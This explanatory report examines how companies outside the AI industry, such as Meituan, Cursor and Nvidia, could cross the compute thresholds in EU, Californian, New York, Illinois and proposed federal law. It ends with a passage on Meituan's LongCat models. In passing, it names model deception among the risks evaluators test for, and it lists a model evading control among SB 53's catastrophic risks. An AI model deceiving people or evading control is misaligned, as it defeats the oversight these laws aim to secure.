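# How companies that do not see themselves as AGI developers would notice they had become one

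## What makes a company a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They build such models on purpose, say so, and test them for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Very large models are now also trained by companies whose main business is food delivery, coding tools, chips, robots, car rides or content feeds. One of these companies could train a model that reaches the level at which frontier developers run such tests and the law imposes duties, and it is not obvious who in the company would notice, or how.

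How a company describes itself, how the law classes it and what its models can do are separate matters, and they can come apart.

Self-description is the weakest guide to the other two, but it affects how a company behaves. A company that thinks of itself as a delivery business tends to hire, budget and report as one, and it may employ nobody to look for dangerous capabilities. It may also stay out of the organizations where developers share information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, requires member firms to show, among other things, that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). A firm that does not see itself as a frontier developer has little reason to gather that evidence.

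Legislators wanted something easier to check than capability, and they mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's threshold for its strictest class of models is 10^25 FLOP, and the thresholds in California and New York are 10^26 FLOP (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, point out that a company can estimate compute before development, that outsiders can verify it, and that it rises with cost, so the rules fall on well-funded companies. The Commission nonetheless calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note on the EU rules by the law firm Slaughter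 and May.

The proxy can wrongly include a model or wrongly leave one out. A model may stay above a fixed legal threshold long after others have surpassed it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on tests of general ability.

### Models, AGI and the frontier

The laws and the laboratories' tests mainly concern general-purpose models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as summarising text or writing computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make them. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After each mistake, training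 slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer then refines the model in post-training, which may involve training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) or rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but the term has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it "frustratingly nebulous" and proposes measuring AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and adapts tests from human psychology to measure them. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google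 DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, Hassabis's partly because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

An outsider does not learn much when a company says it is not building AGI. The company is denying that it has that goal, and it may not have said what it means by AGI. The EU, California and New York rules also do not use AGI as their test.

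"Frontier" is easier to define because it is a comparison. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is at most twelve months behind the best in the world on a wide range of benchmarks (standardised tests of ability). The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page has a similar definition: a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Under either definition, a company has to compare its model with what others have released, and the result can change while its own model stays the same.

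Brundage and colleagues count a company as the developer if it trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of an existing one, by training it further or by adding major features such as the use of software tools. They do not count a company that only puts somebody else's model into its product.

Frontier laboratories test whether a new model could help cause severe harm. Other companies might not run these dangerous-capability evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share non-public information with outside evaluators, the work mostly concerns biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by the model. Unlike an estimate of compute, these evaluations require a trained model.

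### Two ways to count training compute

Suppose a company trains a language model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The model is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a network into parts and sends each token through only a few of them, so only 20 billion parameters are active for any one token.

One method works from the design of the model. Running a token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, so 2 operations. Training then needs a pass in the opposite direction, to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much, so another 4. Hence:

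training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

= 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

If the company put all 200 billion parameters into the formula, instead of only the active ones, it would get 1.2 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that it had crossed the EU's line. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) do use the total number of parameters in this formula, but for dense models, in which every parameter is active.

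The other method ignores the design and counts machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which documents how this research group fills its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% for large runs. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format. If the invented company ran 1,000 of them for 35 days, or 3.02 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

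1,000 × (3.02 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

In practice, the two methods rarely agree so closely. Erben and colleagues note that their results can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. With good inputs, the simple formula comes close to a detailed calculation. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. The Commission accepts any method that a provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

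### Routes to the frontier, and signals along the way

The simplest way for a company to become a frontier AI developer is to train larger and larger models for its own product until one is near the frontier. A company can also take a model that someone else trained, often one that anyone can download, and train it further. Such a company is usually called a downstream modifier. A third way is to buy a developer, along with its models and staff.

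The remaining, newer route is for a company to use AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with software tools, to work on its own AI research. Sexton reported in May 2026 that AI had written nearly all the code of two agent products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. This suggests that a small team can now attempt more. It does not show that a newcomer can catch up this way, because it is evidence about engineering more than research and both products come from frontier laboratories. Outsiders would find this route the hardest to observe, because the company may never release the system doing the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists systems that AI companies use only internally among the things the public and policymakers know least about.

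Spending and compute are the earliest signs on most of these routes. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer planning its infrastructure three to twelve months before training has an approximate parameter count and an upper limit on its chips. Two to six weeks before training, small-scale experiments make its compute estimate more reliable. The developer commits the chips in the last days before training and can then state the total compute with high confidence, so Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the Commission at that point. A company that buys a finished model skips all these stages.

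Test results come later and relate more directly to risk. A company has commercial reasons to run ordinary benchmarks, and a score close to those of the best models is itself a warning. But it has no similar commercial reason to check whether a customer-service model can help with a cyberattack.

Outsiders may reach a judgement before the company does. Epoch AI can estimate the compute behind a model whose maker has published almost nothing. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curves to estimate the unknown model's compute from its scores. Epoch labels its estimates by confidence, and the lowest grade allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. In July 2025 it had identified at least 201 models above the much lower compute threshold at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose,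 and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* Epoch therefore could not be sure about more than a third of the candidates. Cloud providers are better placed to judge because they hold billing and performance data on the training runs they host, though Erben and colleagues doubt that European regulators could easily compel them to share it.

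### Whether a company could arrive without noticing

There is a serious case for thinking that none of this is a real problem. On this view, no company becomes a frontier developer by accident, and one that claims to be surprised deserves little sympathy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected frontier developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run in 2024. A board has to approve sums like that, and someone has to reserve the chips months ahead and recruit scarce specialists. Those specialists will know how their model compares with the best in the world, because companies usually spend this much in order to match or beat the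 best. Erben and colleagues, who drew partly on informal talks with employees of AI companies, assume that any major developer keeps careful accounts of its compute and can easily produce the estimate.

A company can have an accurate account of what it spent on an AI model and still not know which duties or risks come with that model.

Cost is a weaker warning sign than it seems, because a single training run that crosses a legal threshold can cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system from nothing. The invented company above used 840,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1.7 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same chips would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A large delivery or ride-hailing business could approve that as one engineering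 project among many.

Further training can take even less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation can bring a developer closer to the frontier but cannot advance it. Erben and colleagues examined one post-training step for Tülu 405B, whose base model had taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 as much, and raised the average test score slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2. They are concerned that methods using so little compute can sharply improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for severe risk, while adding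 almost nothing to a model's compute total.

People also disagree about what to include in the compute total, so the same project could fall on either side of a threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this omits the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that V3 learned from. They would count such "teacher" models, but the Commission's guidelines leave them out. The guidelines do count the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples that an AI model writes), including examples that the company throws away. This can add a lot of compute. If a model of the same size writes ten answers for each one that the company keeps, generation takes 20 operations per active parameter for every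 token kept, against 6 for training on it. Erben and colleagues would rather exclude synthetic data, though they concede that the text of the AI Act suggests otherwise.

Compute bills also don't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, so someone has to decide to test for it. The person who tracks chip-hours may not know the law, and the company's lawyer may never hear that a model meant for customer service has become good at finding software vulnerabilities. The objection is therefore strong against a company that claims not to know how much compute it used, but much weaker against one that knows the figure and has never asked what follows from it.

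Meituan (food delivery), Cursor (a coding tool) and Nvidia (chips) are test cases for both positions. If developers that spend enough to be at the frontier also realize that they are there, companies like these should be able to show risk tests and notices to regulators soon after their large training runs. If not, some of them will have published detailed parameter counts and benchmark scores but almost nothing about severe risks.

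## The legal thresholds a company must check itself against

Whether Meituan, Cursor or Nvidia has obligations to a regulator depends on where it offers its model, how much compute went into the model and, in the American states, the company's revenue. The European Union has the lowest thresholds, and a company can cross them without selling a model, so a careful lawyer would check them first.

### The European Union

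The EU's AI Act classes a large model as a general-purpose AI model if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It puts the model in a higher class, general-purpose models with systemic risk, if its capabilities also match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

"A wide range of distinct tasks" is hard to measure, so companies use a number from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally belongs to the lower class if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, according to the Commission's questions and answers about the guidelines. The guidelines include eight reference models with 600 million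 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Training the invented company's 200-billion-parameter model took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twelve times the threshold.

The indication has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech or only reads text aloud is too narrow to belong to the class, even at 10^24 FLOP, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported. A smaller model can belong to the class if it is general enough. A model that only ranks videos or plans courier routes does not meet the indication, however much compute it uses, because it generates no language, images or video.

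The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Commission counts offering the model through an app or a cloud service as "placing on the market", as well as using it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A delivery company that never sold access to its model could therefore be a provider if it used the model to run its European customer service. The location of the company's headquarters makes no difference.

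Providers in the lower class must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Some of these duties do not apply if the company releases the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence. None of the duties requires testing for dangerous capabilities.

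The Act sets stricter requirements for models with the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks also start if it becomes known that the model will meet the threshold, so a company may owe the notice before it has finished training. The provider must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which testers try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act's open-source exemptions no longer apply.

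A company can contest the classification by arguing in its notice that its model, despite the compute used to train it, does not match the most advanced ones. A food delivery company whose model scored far below the leaders would have a reasonable case, but it would need test results to support it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the company. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that waited for the answer before testing would already be late in meeting them.

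The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This provision could cover a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger one. A company could therefore learn what it has built from the regulator, provided that the regulator or the panel knows about the model.

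The duties began on 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, offered to work informally with companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, more than twenty times the estimated $14 million in chip rental for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a company that has said nothing about an older model may not yet be breaking the law.

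The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company has little reason to ignore them.

### Training someone else's model further

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider in its own right if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission judges this case by case but will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. The rule applies only to downstream companies. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the result remains the same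 model however much compute it adds, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025).

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before the presumption applied, which is more than the total training compute that puts a new model in the upper class. The post-training step that raised Tülu 405B's average score used about 1/25,000 of that allowance. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, as the Commission intended, but a modification that used little compute and sharply improved one dangerous skill would also fall below the threshold.

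Developers often do not publish their compute, and the guidelines have fallback thresholds for a company that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold for the modification is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Slaughter and May set out. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

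These values are usually stricter than the true ones. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the fallback is about a quarter of the real allowance. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company that knew this figure could add 10^24 FLOP, while one that did not could add only a thirtieth as much. It is therefore useful to ask the original developer for the figure.

A company that does cross the threshold only has to document its own changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

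The one-third rule can leave a gap at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk, but the addition is less than a third of the original. On the one-third rule alone, the company is not a provider. The original developer's model was below the threshold, so neither company would have a clear duty to notify the Commission.

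### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Act's text, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to.

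An unwilling company could dispute the word "designed" by arguing that it designed its model for restaurant orders or computer code, and that any wider ability was a by-product. That argument would be hard to sustain if the company had trained the model on general text and then advertised its scores on general benchmarks. It would be more plausible for a model trained mostly on driving data.

A company that has started a training run intending to use more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even before it reaches that number, so the relevant evidence is its training plan.

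The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that trains its own model in several stages has to add up the compute from all of them. The rule is less clear when somebody else did the earlier training. On one reading, a company that put 2 × 10^25 operations into a model somebody else had trained with 9 × 10^25 would have a frontier model, because the sum is 1.1 × 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used only 2 × 10^25 itself. Its lawyer would rely on that definition, and a cautious lawyer would also keep a record of both figures.

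The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a large car maker or delivery company would enter the heavier tier with its first frontier model. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has many customers may stay in the lighter tier for years.

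Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

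A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, which matters if it keeps its most capable model for its own engineers.

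The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, and the fine is up to $1 million per violation. A fine that size gives a company with billions in revenue little financial reason to find out whether the statute covers it.

The committee's analysis notes that legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider how simple it is to determine whether a company is covered, how far the company can tell this before training or deploying a model, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature also recorded that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require another law.

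New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and lacks the whistleblower protections common in similar frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Legislators modelled it on the other two, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It adds a requirement that an independent third party audit large developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement, which would have started in 2030.

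The three state laws define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" similarly enough that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats them as one emerging framework. A company that has checked itself against California's text has little left to check for the other two. Illinois differs in requiring an outside auditor to review the company's procedures every year. The auditor might notice something the company's staff had missed, but would arrive only after the company had recognised that it is a large frontier developer.

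### The federal bills

Congress has passed none of the proposals for a national law. A draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden the three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also applied a revenue threshold to all frontier developers, not only large ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore have trained frontier models without any obligations under the act.

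The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closed that gap. It keeps California's 10^26 operations, again including later fine-tuning, and has no minimum revenue for the basic duties. The higher tiers depend on revenue and on spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and a company has to exceed both figures:

| Tier in the July text | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
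|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

A delivery company with $20 billion in revenue that spent $300 million on AI and trained one model using more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer in California, but would stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, a company would have to repeat the calculation on the first day of each month, and would have at least 90 days to publish a safety framework after entering the large tier. The regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but the text gives it no power to lower them. Congress would have to do that itself if small amounts of compute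 became enough to produce dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, the FRONTIER Act, so these figures may change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other bills in early December. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The comparison gives no compute or revenue threshold for any of them.

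The threshold Congress chooses would matter a great deal to companies outside the AI industry. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked another draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A company that now has no duties under the state laws because its model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would have to check again if Congress chose 10^25.

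### What to count

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises several disputes over the compute total beyond those about synthetic data and "teacher" models. Training runs regularly fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the repeated part counts twice. It is also unclear whether to count computing used on an experimental technique that yields no improvement. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, almost all of the computing behind a popular service might count as training, and the total would no longer distinguish a powerful model from a heavily used one.

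Their hardest case concerns AI that does AI research. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model that stays below the threshold but may be just as capable. A legislator could count the new model as above the threshold because of its origin, but would then have to decide what to do if people had contributed half of the idea, or if the new model discovered the next design.

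Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they worry that states may answer them differently, so that the same model counts as a frontier model in one state but not in another. They also worry that companies will choose the method that keeps them just below the threshold. A more ordinary danger for a company that has never thought of itself as an AI developer is that its engineers will report the figure for the final training run, because that is the number they have, and nobody will add the earlier stages.

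Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Observers once assumed that pre-training took about 99% of a model's training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 estimates of post-training's share had risen to between 10 and 20%. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, also improved when given more computing time per question, and the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini's training compute almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. A system of dozens of such models working together could be more capable than one large model, even if none of them crossed a threshold.

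### A trigger based on the company's spending

For these reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the duties mainly on the company. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim to produce models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to or above typical human thinking. That aim can be "express or foreseeable", so a company could not avoid the duties just by announcing that it was not building AGI. They offer the wording as an illustration and say that legislators could use another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

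Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI resembles banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. American regulators therefore supervise many financial firms as whole companies, whereas they approve medicines, which change slowly, one at a time. A spending trigger would also cover risks that have little to do with any single model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or a saboteur on the staff. With such a trigger, lawyers would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

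A more direct approach would be to start the duties when a model shows a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, so it would be unwise to base the law's coverage on them. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Such a rule would also give companies a reason not to investigate their models or publish what they find. A company that pays for a test and finds that its model can help with a cyberattack would take on legal duties it could have avoided by not testing. The public would suffer because it depends on developers for most of its knowledge about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow a capability trigger for clearly dangerous models, but only with caution.

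Companies outside the AI industry have an especially strong incentive not to test whether they have crossed a legal threshold. A frontier laboratory has a reputation for safety to protect, but hardly anyone expects a food delivery company to publish such tests, so skipping them does not hurt its reputation.

Compute thresholds mostly avoid this problem, since a company cannot lower its FLOP count by not measuring it. But the EU's power to designate models preserves some of the incentive to avoid testing, because a company that publishes excellent scores for a small model gives the Commission evidence for a designation. The right to contest a classification encourages testing, since a company needs test results to show that its model is weak, but it does so most for companies that expect low scores.

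The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose recommendations informed SB 53, warned in its 2025 report that company-based triggers could cover established firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. This concern is justified for triggers based on overall size. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue would exceed any plausible revenue threshold before it had trained a single model, and a headcount threshold would cover it too. The concern is much less convincing as an objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI is doing more than exploring it.

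Their proposal has the opposite weakness. At $2 per chip-hour and the same efficiency as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million in chip rental. A ride-hailing company could do one every year, pay its researchers well and still spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for a world in which many firms can build them. They are less concerned about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one.

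SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act compromise by using compute to decide whether a company has any duties, and facts about the company to decide how heavy those duties are. This avoids the working group's problem, since a supermarket chain without a frontier model has no duties. In practice, the laws also reach the ride-hailing company if its training run exceeds 10^26 operations and someone there counts them.

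### How many models are above the lines

A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. They combined two estimates of annual growth in the total computing power used for AI, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for a central estimate of 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computing power to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

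Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest consistently accounted for about 90% of the total. The size of the largest future run is uncertain, so they let its share of each year's training compute vary, mostly between 5 and 50%. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecast for the number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

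| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its intervals, but this is weaker support than it appears because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. For the end of 2024, it gave 23 models above 10^25, close to the 24 Epoch AI had found, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. The forecast misses obscure models because it relies on a database of notable ones. It also includes models that have no legal duties in Europe because their developers never offer them there.

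Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models, the newest from mid-2025. That count falls between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so their forecast was on track at that point, but the list is too old to test their forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The projection of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, even though Epoch started from investment in the largest training run and they started from the world's total compute.

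Some of the 33 models come from companies that few people would call AI laboratories. Epoch estimates that Metabrain, from the oil company Saudi Aramco, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just above the EU's threshold. It gives the same estimate for Pangu Ultra, from the phone and telecoms equipment maker Huawei. Nvidia and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, are also on the list.

Epoch could not rule out another 22 models. In its own checks, its estimates from benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25.

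Epoch's search is more likely to find some companies than others. Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough chips, looked briefly at others already in its database, and then searched leaderboards and popular downloads. This search would probably miss a company outside the industry that used a large model only internally. Epoch also counts a model and its later versions as one, so a company that heavily modified someone else's model would not add to the total.

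If the forecasts are right, exceeding a fixed compute threshold will soon be a poor indicator that a company is near the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold that is too broad imposes needless regulation on fairly harmless models. Kumar and Manning examined a moving threshold that would cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could manage that number more easily, but a company would find it harder to know whether its model was covered. It can calculate before training whether it will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but whether it will be within a factor of ten of the largest run also depends on its competitors, many of which keep their compute secret.

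Outsiders also have difficulty learning which companies have notified the Commission. The Commission has published the procedure for reporting a model above 10^25 FLOP, but its guidance does not name any company that has used it. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Companies often disclose whether they have signed the code of practice, and Meta publicly refused to, but outsiders cannot tell from a signature which models a company has reported. If a company publishes a model's parameter and token counts, outsiders can use them to estimate its training compute. When the estimate is close to 10^25 FLOP, they usually cannot tell whether the company notified the Commission, decided that the model was below the threshold, or never checked.

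## Meituan: a food delivery company with a model at the EU threshold

Meituan, a Beijing company best known for food delivery, has published enough about its model LongCat-2.0 for outsiders to estimate the training compute at almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Meituan's engineers clearly knew how large the model was, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone at the company considered the legal implications of that size or tested the model for severe risks.

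### From LongCat-Flash to LongCat-2.5

In 2025 Meituan released LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters. According to the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model uses fewer parameters for easy tokens than for hard ones, with between 18.6 and 31.3 billion active per token, averaging 27 billion. The team trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, using tens of thousands of chips. The formula based on active parameters and tokens gives 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The true total is somewhat higher, because the team first trained a model half the size and then enlarged it.

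Meituan opened a preview of its successor, LongCat-2.0, for testing on 24 April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (2026). For about two months before the full launch on 30 June, developers could also use LongCat-2.0 for free on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. It was listed there as Owl Alpha, and developers did not know who had made it until the launch. Owl Alpha processed about 10 trillion tokens a month, according to a review by AlphaSignal that Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026) summarises.

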